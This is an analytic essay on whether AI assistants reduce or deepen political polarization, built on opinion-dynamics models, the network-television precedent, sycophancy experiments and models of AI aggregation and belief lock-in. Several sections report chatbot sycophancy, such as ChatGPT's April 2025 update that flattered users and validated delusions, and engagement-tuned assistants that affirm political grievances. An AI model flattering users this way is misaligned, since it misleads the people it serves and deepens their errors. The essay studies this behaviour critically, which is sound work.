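Even when the chatbots knew the user's politics, they moved hardliners on both sides away from extreme positions, on average. They also almost never agreed with conspiracy theories, such as claims of rigged elections or a link between vaccines and autism. People who post on social media believe such theories more often than the general population does.

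We can learn little from the size of these shifts, because it follows from Burn-Murdoch's assumed 80/20 weighting, which sets β to 0.2 in the model. If a user at +1 talks to a chatbot whose answer is at +0.2, the user's new opinion is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.84. The weighting guarantees that any answer less extreme than the user's opinion will moderate it. The test does measure where the chatbots' answers lie, and that result is informative, because a chatbot that simply repeated its user's view would have left the user at +1.

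Rosen-Birch objects that the 20 percent figure has no sound basis. Burn-Murdoch cited a study of AI persuasion in *Science*, but researchers in that study told the models to persuade people, and they did not find that users generally move 20 percent of the way toward a model's ordinary answer. Rosen-Birch also doubts that a language model playing a voter responds as a voter would. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), the *Science* study also found that the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate, which is a further problem for the optimists.

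Trials with real people partly answer this objection. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two experiments with representative American samples in which chatbots reduced polarization over the war in Ukraine and immigration policy. In the first, polarization fell by 20 percentage points, and the reduction lasted for a month. This is good evidence that an assistant can bring people closer when someone sets it up to do so, but weaker evidence about people who ask a question in passing. Neither Walter's experiments nor Burn-Murdoch's test put users back among like-minded friends afterwards to see whether the change would last. Grisold and Schneider's simulation included discussion within groups, but its participants were also language models.

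The political scale is another weakness. After an exchange with Burn-Murdoch, the blogger behind From Arse to Elbow concluded that the survey questions exaggerate differences between Democrats and Republicans, and that the "far left" end of the scale is roughly where Barack Obama stood. If so, some of the hardliners whose views the chatbots moderated were ordinary party supporters. The blogger also objects to treating "moderate" and "expert-aligned" as the same thing. On climate change, for example, news outlets that gave skeptics equal time in the name of balance moved away from expert opinion.

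This objection exposes a difference between Smith, who expects an assistant's views to be near the national average, and Williams, who expects them to be near expert opinion. On vaccines and autism, an assistant at the national average would express some doubt. The chatbots in the test almost never did, which fits Williams's description better. In the model, the source's position doesn't affect how far the gap narrows, because it cancels out, but it does change what the groups end up believing.

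The position no longer cancels if each group uses a different assistant. Suppose conservatives all use one at +0.2 and liberals all use one at −0.2. With Δ for the distance between the two assistants, the lasting gap becomes

D = (γD₀ + βΔ) / (1 − (1−β−γ)λ)

With γ = 0.2, λ = 0.8, β = 0.1 and a starting gap of 2, the gap settles at 1.00 when the audience is split between the two assistants, compared with 0.91 for one shared assistant and 1.11 for none. The split therefore loses a little under half of the narrowing that a shared assistant produces. With these values, the two assistants would have to be 0.89 apart before they stopped narrowing the gap. The differences between Grok and its rivals weaken the case for convergence but do not overturn it, provided that each assistant remains much more moderate than the people who choose it.

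### The network-television precedent

Television history offers evidence from a whole society over decades. In the mid-1960s, 90 percent of American television sets in use at the dinner hour were tuned to a newscast on NBC, ABC or CBS, according to research that Matthews cites. With only three networks competing, each sought the widest audience and had little reason to stand out, so their newscasts were very similar.

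Campante and Hojman (2013), in *Media and Polarization*, used the uneven arrival of television to test whether it made American politics less polarized. The Second World War, and then a federal freeze on new station licenses that began in 1948, delayed television in some places, so similar counties got it in different years for reasons that had little to do with their politics.

An earlier version by Campante and Hojman (2010) describes the design in detail. It covers about 2,900 counties between 1940 and the late 1960s and measures each county's position by the voting record of its member of the House of Representatives, on a standard left-right scale. "Relative polarization" is the distance between that position and the average across all counties in the same year. The analysis compares how this distance changed in counties that had received television for different lengths of time, allowing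 for fixed differences between counties and for trends within each region.

Campante and Hojman estimated that each additional year of television reduced relative polarization by 0.0056 points, with a standard error of 0.0018. Over two decades, the reduction is about 0.11, or roughly one standard deviation. Distance from the fixed center of the scale also fell, by 0.0031 a year. The estimates barely changed when they controlled for population, urbanization, race and education.

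However, these figures describe politicians and are only indirect evidence about the groups' beliefs. Campante and Hojman consider two ways television might have moved representatives toward the center. It could have made citizens' views more alike or brought moderates who had not voted before to the polls. They use turnout to distinguish between the two. If views converge, parties move closer together and people have less reason to vote, whereas new voters raise turnout.

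Turnout fell by about 0.14 percentage points per year of television, which supports the explanation that views converged. But adding demographic controls shrinks the estimate to 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero. Differences between places are more persuasive evidence. Television lowered turnout where most homes already had radio and raised it where few did, so it seems to have drawn in new voters mainly where it was people's first easy source of news. Yet polarization fell most in the richest and best-educated counties, where fewer people would have been new to political news. The fall was 0.0118 a year in the top third of counties by income and 0.0021 in the bottom third.

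The history of radio also suggests that the convergence came from people hearing the same content, whatever the technology. In the 1920s, radio was local, and stations in Chicago, for example, often served particular ethnic groups. By the late 1940s, almost every station belonged to one of four national networks. In the 2010 version, exposure to radio went with lower polarization only where the stations were affiliated with a network, though this is a correlation and weaker than the television evidence. Radio also complicates Matthews's classification, since one medium could be diverging in one decade and converging in the next. The Argument's essay finds a similar mixture in printing, which broke the Catholic Church's hold on Europe but also gave England a standard written language.

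An assistant resembles network television only if its users receive the same content, which audits of personalized answers can check. Its reach is also smaller so far. Kotran reports that about a quarter of American adults use chatbots every day, and they can still open a social media feed or turn on a partisan cable channel. Television replaced newspapers and local radio that had offered more variety, but an assistant that people use alongside other media would have a weaker effect.

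Television was not the main reason for the consensus of the period either. Polarization in the House fell much further between the 1920s and the 1940s, before most homes had a set, than in the following two decades. Campante and Hojman think television amplified changes that had other causes. From Arse to Elbow similarly points out that the parties began to move apart in the 1970s, long before social media, so a technology that undid the effects of social media would leave the older causes in place.

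### What the networks agreed on

Writers who hope for a new period of shared facts concede that the last one had serious faults. Matthews describes a consensus that was "inherently limited and slanted". In 1961, the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for speaking in favor of the Freedom Riders, activists challenging racial segregation on buses in the South. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) says that the same media environment helped the government "wage a barbaric war in the name of lies".

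The networks relied heavily on officials and other established figures for their news. Three newscasts that quote the same officials share the same mistakes, so viewers who switched channels to check a story could easily hear the error again. The Argument describes AI companies as having overlapping data and a shared pool of researchers, which is a similar weakness, although the essay presents this overlap as a reason to expect agreement. It acknowledges that a shared reality may not be true, and Noah Smith likewise warns that bringing people into agreement does not make them right.

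The old consensus could change with the mood of the country. A few years after the firing, news organizations had shifted along with the public, and Howard K. Smith could say the same things about civil disobedience in the South without trouble. In the averaging model, by contrast, a broadcast source never responds to its audience, so a mistake in its position would last until someone corrected it from outside.

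## The case that assistants drive groups further apart

An AI assistant writes each answer separately, so it can give conservatives and liberals different accounts of the same event, whereas a television network sent the same newscast to every home. Some researchers expect commercial pressure to push assistants toward this, even if the companies that run them never intend it.

### The engagement argument

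William Brady and Eli Finkel, who study polarization at Northwestern University, published *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* in June 2026 as a reply to the optimists who had taken up the *Financial Times* test. They begin with social media. In 2009, Facebook replaced its chronological feed with one sorted by popularity, and Twitter and YouTube made similar changes. The companies didn't set out to polarize anyone, but they earned more from advertising when people stayed longer, and posts about moral outrage and conflict between groups held people's attention. Users who got likes for an angry post also learned to write more of them.

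Brady and Finkel expect assistants to repeat this history, with flattery in place of outrage. Leading assistants already show sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they already believe or want to hear, even about politics. Now that companies sell advertising in chatbots, they earn more when people keep talking, and people rarely come back for something that challenges them. A company that tunes its assistant to hold attention will therefore end up with one that validates each user's political grievances. OpenAI has promised that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers, but Brady and Finkel think this promise doesn't address the problem, because the incentive to hold attention affects how the company designs the assistant.

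Brady and Finkel also question the evidence on the other side. Chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories and softened partisan attitudes, but in those studies researchers had built the chatbots to challenge users with evidence. Brady and Finkel argue that an assistant tuned for engagement would do the opposite. Their objection is fair for results like Walter's but weaker against Burn-Murdoch, who tested ordinary chatbots. To answer that result, they rely mostly on a prediction that the products will change.

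They answer the objection that a chatbot is not a social network by arguing that the business model matters more than the technology, and that broadcast television also made its money by capturing attention. But Campante and Hojman's evidence suggests that the American television networks brought politics closer together, even though they depended on advertising. Democrats and Republicans saw the same newscast, so one that flattered Democrats would have lost Republican viewers. Advertising seems more likely to divide people when a company can show them different things, as a social media feed does and an assistant can.

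Experiments support the claim that people return to chatbots that agree with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. People whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about 13 percent more likely to return to it, and participants often described such chatbots as "objective" or "fair". *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar preference in three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Participants chose chatbots that agreed with them. They judged these chatbots unbiased and saw those that disagreed as highly biased.

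In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering, then began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the rewards in training, which probably weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt the new version was slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI launched it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes a *New York Times* investigation, adds that users had returned more often to this version in tests. ChatGPT carried no advertising at the time, so the pressure to flatter can exist without it.

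An older worry concerns individuals more than groups. Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show*, an essay by the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu, predicts that everyone will live in a private "filter bubble", with a personal assistant that learns their tastes and rewrites everything they read online to suit them. Because a language model can write a separate article for every reader, even two fans of the same college football team may no longer read the same account of how their team is doing.

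### When an assistant agrees more than friends do

In the model, mirroring (κ) measures how far an assistant's answer moves from its common position toward the view of the user's group. In an example from Batista and Griffiths's *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a chatbot will probably say yes whether a user asks if movies are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. An assistant can also infer a person's politics from earlier conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Center for Information Technology Policy, 2026) points out that ChatGPT may remember where someone works and take it into account when they ask who to vote for.

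If the two groups' current averages are A and B, the assistant's answers to them are

s + κ(A − s) and s + κ(B − s)

The parameter κ sets how far the assistant moves its answer from s toward a group's average belief. It gives both groups s when κ = 0 and repeats each group's own average back to it when κ = 1. If s = 0, κ = 0.5 and the groups' averages are +0.6 and −0.6, the assistant answers +0.3 to the first group and −0.3 to the second.

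The two answers differ by κ(A − B), or κD. People give the assistant a weight of β, so the belief gap in the next round is

D(t+1) = (1−β−γ)λD(t) + βκD(t) + γD₀

Once the gap stops changing, it is

D = γD₀ / (1 − (1−β−γ)λ − βκ)

The next table uses the same segregated groups as before, with λ = 0.8, γ = 0.2 and a starting gap of 2. Without an assistant, the gap settles at 1.11.

| Mirroring (κ) | Lasting gap at β = 0.1 | Lasting gap at β = 0.3 |
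|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.33 |

At κ = 0.8, the assistant makes no difference, however much people rely on it. Without an assistant, the denominator of the fraction is 1 − (1−γ)λ, and the assistant adds β(λ − κ) to it. The gap therefore widens exactly when κ is greater than λ, and β affects only the size of the change.

This threshold exists because people's contacts also tend to share their views. Let M be the midpoint between the groups. A member of the first group hears an average opinion of M + λ(A − M) from their contacts, which has the same form as the assistant's answer, with λ in place of κ. At h = 9, that average is 80 percent as far from the midpoint as the group's own opinion, so an assistant widens the gap only if it agrees with people more than their contacts do.

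The more segregated the groups are, the harder it is for an assistant to pass that test. An assistant with κ = 0.8 and β = 0.1 widens the gap from 0.67 to 0.70 at h = 3 but narrows it from 1.43 to 1.38 at h = 19. Other models with personalized content can behave differently. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a model in which people tend to follow the majority around them. In that model, tightly clustered networks promote echo chambers, and algorithms that show people opinions like their own amplify those echo chambers.

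The threshold also assumes that the assistant takes weight evenly from all of a person's conversations. If it replaces only talk with like-minded friends, even an assistant that only agrees leaves the gap at 1.11, because one source of agreement replaces another. If it replaces all talk with the other group, which has a weight of 0.08 in this example, an assistant that only agrees keeps the gap at its starting value of 2, because nobody hears the other side.

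With κ between 0 and 1, mirroring can preserve disagreement but cannot push the groups further apart than they began. Rathje and colleagues' results suggest that real flattery can do more. They found that brief conversations with agreeing chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and they traced this to a one-sided presentation of facts. Someone who mildly favors gun control and hears five new arguments for it and none against has, in effect, listened to a source more extreme than they are, which corresponds to a κ above 1. With β = 0.1 and the other values unchanged, κ would have to exceed 2.4 for the groups to end up further apart than they started.

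How Bergstrom and Ogbunu's private worlds affect the gap between groups depends on why those worlds differ. If each person's assistant repeats that person's own view, the two group averages behave as they do at κ = 1, and members of the same group also stay further apart from each other. If the worlds differ for reasons unrelated to group, the differences average out within each group, and the gap narrows just as it would with a common source. In that case, people could share fewer facts with their neighbors while the two groups moved closer together on average.

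An assistant might also mirror a user's past views. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes such an assistant as a moving version of the Friedkin–Johnsen anchor. A delay alone does not change the lasting gap, because past and present views are the same once opinions settle. But if the assistant never updates its initial estimate of the user's views, its weight acts as extra anchoring. At β = 0.1, the gap then settles at 1.36, compared with 1.18 for an assistant that mirrors users' current views.

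### Rival assistants and one-sided use

Groups can also hear different things because they use different products. Suppose one group's assistant is fixed at +1 and the other's at −1. With Δ = 2 in the earlier formula for two assistants, the gap is (0.4 + 0.2)/0.44, or 1.36 again. This is worse than pure flattery because a flattering assistant follows its users as they moderate, while a partisan one keeps repeating the original position. Without anchoring, rival assistants would still keep the groups 0.71 apart, whereas mirroring with κ below 1 would only delay agreement.

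The leading assistants in Burn-Murdoch's test were much closer together than that, so the calculation is more relevant to a future in which companies build assistants for one political side and that side adopts them.

A single assistant can widen the gap too if only one group uses it. Let the first group give it a weight of 0.1 while the second ignores it. Once opinions settle, the averages satisfy

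A = 0.7(0.9A + 0.1B) + 0.2 + 0.1s

B = 0.8(0.1A + 0.9B) − 0.2

An assistant that favors its users (+1) leaves a gap of 1.22, compared with 1.02 for a neutral one (0). The table compares these cases with the others at β = 0.1.

| Who uses which assistant | First group | Second group | Lasting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses one | 0.56 | −0.56 | 1.11 |
| Both use one neutral assistant | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.91 |
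| Both use one that purely agrees (κ = 1) | 0.59 | −0.59 | 1.18 |
| Each uses its own, at +1 and −1 | 0.68 | −0.68 | 1.36 |
| Only the first group uses one, at +1 | 0.71 | −0.51 | 1.22 |
| Only the first group uses one, at 0 | 0.43 | −0.59 | 1.02 |

If both groups used an assistant with a position of +1, the gap would narrow to 0.91, the same as with a neutral assistant. If only the first group uses it, the gap widens only when the assistant's position is above +0.44, the average opinion that group's members hear from their contacts when there is no assistant. So this case also depends on how the assistant's position compares with the opinions of its users' friends.

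Hanania cites evidence that the American right uses AI more than the left does, and he welcomes this difference because he thinks the right has more need of a reliable source. In the model, he is correct that one-sided use can bring groups together, if the assistant is more moderate than its users' friends. That condition may not last if people choose assistants based on politics. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people chose the chatbot that agreed with them, and a group that did the same would tend to adopt an assistant on its own side.

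### Whether flattery pays

Companies also have reasons to restrain flattery. Fortune reported that users complained the April 2025 version of ChatGPT had become ridiculous and unhelpful. OpenAI later promised to block launches over such behavior even when user tests look good. According to ProPakistani's *OpenAI Knew ChatGPT Was Dangerously Sycophantic* (2025), by December 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits and had shifted toward balancing engagement with safety.

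However, these pressures apply mainly to obvious or dangerous flattery. A chatbot that encourages someone's belief that they are God makes headlines, but one that assures a user that their views on immigration are well founded may attract no complaint, especially if the user thinks it is unbiased. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI later brought back a warmer tone because users missed it, and that it aimed to raise daily use by 5 percent by the end of 2025. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem.

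Kotran and Hanania argue that paying customers demand accuracy. Their argument is strongest when the buyer is not the user. A commenter on the LessWrong post *You're absolutely right, Senator* places some hope in employers, who buy assistants for their staff and gain nothing when the assistant flatters an employee. Individual subscribers can cancel, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn't handle the truth about themselves* describes the view that companies are less willing to challenge subscribers because they need to keep them.

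It is less clear what users want. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* reports a survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries. It found that conversations with AI were nearly three times less likely than social media to make people doubt their beliefs, but respondents said they wanted more challenge and correction. People who say this may still return to the chatbot that agrees with them.

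*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) poses the most serious difficulty for Brady and Finkel. About 1,500 Americans made decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as dividing money with a stranger or choosing investments. They first stated which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or went straight to a decision. The ordinary chatbot was measurably sycophantic, but it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in its answers outweighed the flattery. A version told to be more sycophantic did not clearly narrow or widen the gap.

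Participants also found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were no more eager to use it again. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' results, because they compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that disapproved. People may dislike criticism without wanting ever more praise. If so, tuning for engagement might not increase flattery much beyond its present level.

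Few of the tasks touched on political identity, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may have stronger effects when political identity is involved. But they note that Rathje and colleagues found no effect on political attitudes from standard models, only from some models explicitly told to agree or disagree.

Their comparison also differs from the one in the network model. Participants who did not talk to the chatbot talked to nobody, so to move a participant toward the middle, the chatbot only had to be less one-sided than that participant's own opinion (κ below 1). In a network, the assistant takes up time and attention that would have gone to other people, so it has to be less one-sided than they are to narrow the gap. An assistant with κ = 0.9 would move a person who would otherwise talk to nobody toward the middle, but at h = 9 it would still widen the gap between the groups,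 because the conversations it replaced would have moved that person further toward the middle.

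## The case that an assistant which learns from its users spreads a shared error

Companies train AI assistants on text that people wrote, sometimes after consulting an assistant. An assistant can therefore learn beliefs that its own earlier answers helped to form. Two groups that use it would still come to agree, but perhaps on a belief that gives some people's evidence too much weight and other people's too little.

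*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by the economists Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), gives the fullest model of this loop. It adds an AI aggregator to the DeGroot model. The aggregator is an assistant that bases its answers on the population's current beliefs and then gives those answers back to the population.

### How the loop works

Each person starts with one piece of evidence about an unknown quantity and gets no more. The pieces are unbiased and equally reliable, so the best estimate is their simple average.

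In each round, the assistant takes a weighted average of people's beliefs, m(t). The training weights, α, describe how strongly each person or group figures in its training data. A group that writes more online, for example, would have a higher weight. The assistant then mixes this average with its previous answer:

a(t+1) = ρa(t) + (1−ρ)m(t)

The number ρ is the share of the old answer that remains after each retraining, so a low ρ means fast retraining. As before, people rely on the assistant's answer with weight β. As ρ approaches 1, the assistant hardly learns from anyone after its first answer and behaves like a broadcast source fixed at that answer.

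Acemoglu and colleagues prove that everyone reaches a single shared belief with or without the assistant, under much the same conditions as in the plain DeGroot model. The belief gap between groups therefore always closes eventually, and they measure the learning gap, which is the difference between the final belief and the best estimate. If both groups rely on the assistant equally, its answer cancels out of the belief gap, just as a fixed source's answer would. The assistant then speeds up agreement whether or not the groups are approaching the truth.

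### Whose evidence counts

The population has two groups, a majority and a minority, which the paper calls islands. Suppose the majority is twice as large as the minority, h is 5, and the evidence averages 1 in the majority and 0 in the minority. The best estimate is then 0.667. With these starting values, the final belief equals the majority's share of all influence.

Without an assistant, the population settles on 0.759. Members of the majority have more people like themselves to talk to, so each has 11 contacts for every 7 that a member of the minority has. The majority is also twice as large, so it has 22/29 of the influence. Homophily thus produces a learning gap of 0.092 before anyone uses AI.

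The first theorem gives the final belief once people do. With W and x(0) as in the DeGroot model, B for a matrix with each person's reliance on its diagonal and I for the identity matrix, it is

(α + zW)x(0) / (1 + z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ), where z = (1−ρ)α(I − (I−B)W)⁻¹

The first α is what the assistant learned from people before they had talked to each other. The inverse matrix adds up chains of conversation of every length, so z traces the assistant's later training data back through the conversations that shaped it. Dividing by the denominator makes the total influence equal 1.

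If β = 0.2 for both groups, ρ = 0.5, and 90 percent of the training weight is on the majority, then treating each group as one person gives z = 2.038 for the majority and 0.462 for the minority. A majority member hears 10/11 of opinions from the majority and a minority member hears 2/7, so zWx(0) is 2.038 × 10/11 + 0.462 × 2/7, or about 1.984. The final belief is (0.9 + 1.984)/3.5 = 0.824.

When both groups rely on the assistant equally, the formula simplifies to a weighted average of the majority's training weight and the final belief without an assistant. In this example, the training weight counts for 46 percent of that average.

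| Training weight on the majority | Final belief | Learning gap |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.759 | 0.092 |
| 0.90 | 0.824 | 0.157 |
| 0.667, its share of the population | 0.716 | 0.049 |
| 0.56 | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| 0.50 | 0.639 | 0.028 |
| 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.167 |

Training data that matches the population roughly halves the learning gap but does not close it, because most of what the assistant learns has already passed through lopsided conversations. The majority's training weight has to be 0.56, well below its share of the population, to cancel the distortion exactly. An assistant trained with any weight between about 0.36 and 0.76 is better than no assistant. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that such a range always exists when the assistant's designers know how segregated the groups are and how much each group relies on the assistant.

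### Fast and slow retraining

Designers don't know precisely how strong homophily is or how much each group relies on the assistant. The paper's main theorem therefore concerns training weights that improve learning in every environment within a range that covers many levels of homophily and every combination of reliance by the two groups. A range of such weights exists if retraining is slower than some threshold, but not if it is faster. The proof assumes that the lowest h considered is more than twice the ratio of the groups' sizes and the highest is more than twenty times that ratio. It shows that the threshold value of ρ is at least one half.

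Acemoglu and colleagues attribute this to how closely a quickly retrained assistant follows current beliefs. Those beliefs already reflect too much talk within the majority, and the assistant passes the distortion back to the people it came from. A slowly retrained assistant keeps more of its early answers, which it formed before much of the distortion had developed. In the example with training data that matches the population, the final belief is 0.723 with fast retraining (ρ = 0.1) and 0.690 with slow retraining (ρ = 0.9), against a best estimate of 0.667.

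The requirement is very hard to meet. For a majority twice the minority's size and values of h from 5 to 41, the threshold is about ρ = 0.98, so the assistant could replace only 2 percent of its answer in each round. At ρ = 0.5 and h = 41, the majority's training weight would have to be below 0.13 if the majority ignored the assistant, or above 0.89 if the majority relied on it almost completely and the minority hardly at all.

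The conflict arises because people who rely heavily on the assistant listen less to each other, and so pass on less of their own group's evidence. In the earlier case of h = 5 and ρ = 0.5, with training data that matches the population, a minority reliance of 0.5 and a majority reliance of 0.05 give a final belief of 0.771, which is worse than having no assistant. If the two reliances are swapped, the final belief is 0.658, very close to the best estimate.

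The theorem depends on this difference in reliance. If the two groups always relied on the assistant equally, any majority weight between 0.575 and 0.759 would improve learning at every retraining speed and every h of 5 or more. Fast retraining is therefore dangerous mainly when one group uses the assistant much more than the other and its designers don't know which. Hanania's evidence that the American right uses AI more than the left suggests this is a realistic worry. But the theorem also covers cases where one group takes nearly all its opinions from the assistant and the other takes almost none, so it does not show that fast retraining makes a typical population less accurate.

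### Correcting the balance

Suppose both groups rely on the assistant equally. If the majority's training weight is high enough, the assistant makes learning worse at every level of segregation, and the learning gap grows with homophily. For a majority twice the minority's size, the threshold is 0.8, which is the share of influence the majority would have without an assistant if the two groups almost never talked. A training weight above that share pulls the final belief further from the best estimate.

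Giving the minority extra weight remedies this only at moderate levels of segregation. The next table uses a majority training weight of 0.3, with β = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5.

| Homophily (h) | Final belief with no assistant | Final belief with the assistant | Learning gap without | Learning gap with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.633 | 0.000 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 0.759 | 0.685 | 0.092 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.778 | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.000 |
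| 50 | 0.795 | 0.527 | 0.129 | 0.140 |

At h = 1, there is no distortion, so the extra weight creates one. At h = 10, the extra weight almost exactly cancels the majority's advantage. At h = 50, the two groups rarely talk, and the assistant is the main connection between them. The training weight counts for 54 percent of the final belief, compared with 9 percent at h = 1, and the extra weight overcorrects. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever the majority's training weight is below one half and reliance is low enough.

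An assistant narrows the gap between groups' beliefs most in segregated populations, and it also has the most influence over the accuracy of beliefs there. If its training weights are wrong, it misleads these populations most.

### One assistant or many local ones

The last part of the paper compares a single global assistant with several local ones, which could represent local newspapers, professional associations or AI models for particular fields. There are two topics, and each group has evidence about only one. People in a farming district might know about wells, and people in a port about shipping. Each local assistant learns only from the group that knows its topic, and that group also relies on it more than the other group does.

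Under these conditions, local assistants always improve learning on both topics, but replacing them with one global assistant always makes learning worse on at least one topic. In the table, the truth is 1 on each topic and people without evidence start at 0. The other values are the same as in the first example, except that people rely less (0.1) on the local assistant for the other group's topic.

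| | Final belief on the majority's topic | Final belief on the minority's topic |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.759 | 0.241 |
| One global assistant, weights matching the population | 0.716 | 0.284 |
| Two local assistants | 0.856 | 0.509 |

In the proof, a global assistant uses the same training weights for both topics, so the two groups' shares of influence add up to 1, and whatever it gains on one topic it loses on the other. Local assistants avoid this trade-off because each one favors the group that has the evidence.

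However, the comparison is a little unfair to the global assistant. The local assistants have information about whose evidence is relevant, while the global one must weight farmers and dockworkers the same way on every question. A large language model could give more weight to hydrologists when someone asks about wells, and if it did this well, it would behave like a collection of local assistants. The theorem is therefore a stronger argument against uniform training weights than against large companies or general-purpose models. Starting uninformed people at 0 also treats a lack of information as an opinion, which exaggerates the errors in every row.

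### If evidence keeps arriving

The model leaves out any evidence that arrives after the first round. For example, a resident whose tap water starts to smell learns something that no neighbor or assistant told them. The closest feature in the earlier models is anchoring, in which a person's original evidence keeps influencing their belief in every round.

With an anchoring of 0.2 added to the first example, retraining speed no longer affects where opinions settle, because once opinions stop changing, the assistant's answer equals the average of its training data at any speed. The errors also shrink. The population's average belief is 0.722 with no assistant, 0.700 with training data that matches the population and 0.774 with 90 percent of the weight on the majority. With either set of training data, the assistant narrows the belief gap from 0.40 to 0.32, so it brings the groups just as close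 together when it makes the average belief less accurate as when it makes it more accurate.

So lopsided training data is still a danger after this change, but the warning about fast retraining no longer holds. That warning applies best to questions on which people formed their views once and have learned little since, such as a historical controversy or the safety of a product nobody has retested.

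Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) reach a gloomier conclusion with a different model in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They use "lock-in" to mean that one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade away. In their model, the whole population can become permanently certain of a false value, even though everyone takes a new, noisy measurement of the truth at every step.

By contrast, people in this model track how confident they are. Each person combines their own measurements with the assistant's belief and gives more weight to whichever has the higher confidence. The assistant does the same with everyone's reports. Neither accounts for the other's confidence having come partly from them, so both count the same evidence repeatedly.

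Let N − 1 be the number of people, τ₁ the assistant's trust in each of them and τ₂ each person's trust in the assistant, where 1 means trusting a source as much as oneself. Each time confidence passes from the assistant to all its users and back, it is multiplied by (N − 1)τ₁τ₂. If this product is above 1, confidence grows exponentially. New measurements add only the same small amount at each step, so eventually they cannot change anyone's mind. In numerical tests, beliefs converged toward the truth when the product was 0.9, but all 15 runs ended on a false value when it was 1.1.

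With 100 people, both kinds of trust need only exceed 0.1 for the product to pass 1, assuming the assistant adds up its users' confidence as if each were an independent witness. On that assumption, lock-in looks almost unavoidable. If the assistant instead treated all its users together as one witness, τ₁ would be 1/(N−1), and lock-in would require people to trust the assistant more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. The theorem also counts any value that is not exactly right as false, so an assistant that pools early measurements from many people could lock them into a "false" belief that is very close to the truth.

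In the averaging model, by contrast, people give new evidence as much weight in round 100 as in round 1. Whether new evidence can correct a population's shared error therefore depends on whether people become harder to persuade after hearing the same answer repeatedly, and neither model can settle that.

### Signs of lock-in

Qiu and colleagues looked for early signs of lock-in in WildChat, a public collection of chats from a website that gave people free access to ChatGPT. It covers about 838,000 conversations by 167,000 users over a year. They extracted the concepts in people's messages, arranged them in a tree of related ideas and measured how widely the messages spread across it. Their main tests used concepts about morality, politics or religion.

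If users and models are narrowing each other's ideas, diversity should fall over time, and fall faster after each update to a model trained on newer human data. Support for the first prediction was mixed, since the diversity of these value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The second prediction had more support, because the trend turned downward at all three updates in the data. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures showed a decline after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

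This is suggestive evidence that updates changed what people wrote about, though Qiu and colleagues are unsure why. An update might have attracted different tasks or different users. Even a real decline in the variety of topics wouldn't show that people share an error, since they can discuss fewer subjects and still disagree about them, or agree on beliefs that are correct.

Their simulations measured beliefs more directly. A small language model played 100 people, with opinions taken from Reddit on four controversial questions, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", played by the same model, that had read all their opinions. After 200 rounds, nearly everyone held the same view on each question, and that view was always close to one end of the scale. Plain averaging would have left the group somewhere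 in the middle unless the people at one end had most of the influence. The language model seems to have done more than average the opinions, perhaps by favoring whichever view was already popular.

It is unclear whether people would do the same. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with 391 British participants who read Reddit comments on three topics. The models' opinions changed more often than the participants' but by smaller amounts, and the models could not identify which comments people would find convincing. Pohl and colleagues concluded that such simulations are unreliable unless they start from realistic opinions. The lock-in simulation did take its starting opinions from Reddit, but a language model alone determined how its simulated people responded over 200 rounds.

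### Model collapse and knowledge collapse

Acemoglu and colleagues compare their result to model collapse, the decline in quality when AI models learn from the output of earlier models. Rare knowledge disappears first. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, showed this with simple word-prediction models and Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Each model learned from text that the previous one had produced. After twelve generations, the training text contained 20 percent of its original rare words. With 10 percent fresh human text in each generation, 49 percent remained, and with 50 percent, 86 percent did. When each generation also kept all the earlier training text, no rare words disappeared.

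Model collapse can happen without users, because information is lost when one model learns from another's output. An AI aggregator learns from people and influences their beliefs. In its simplest form, it doesn't completely lose anyone's evidence, but it gives that evidence the wrong weight.

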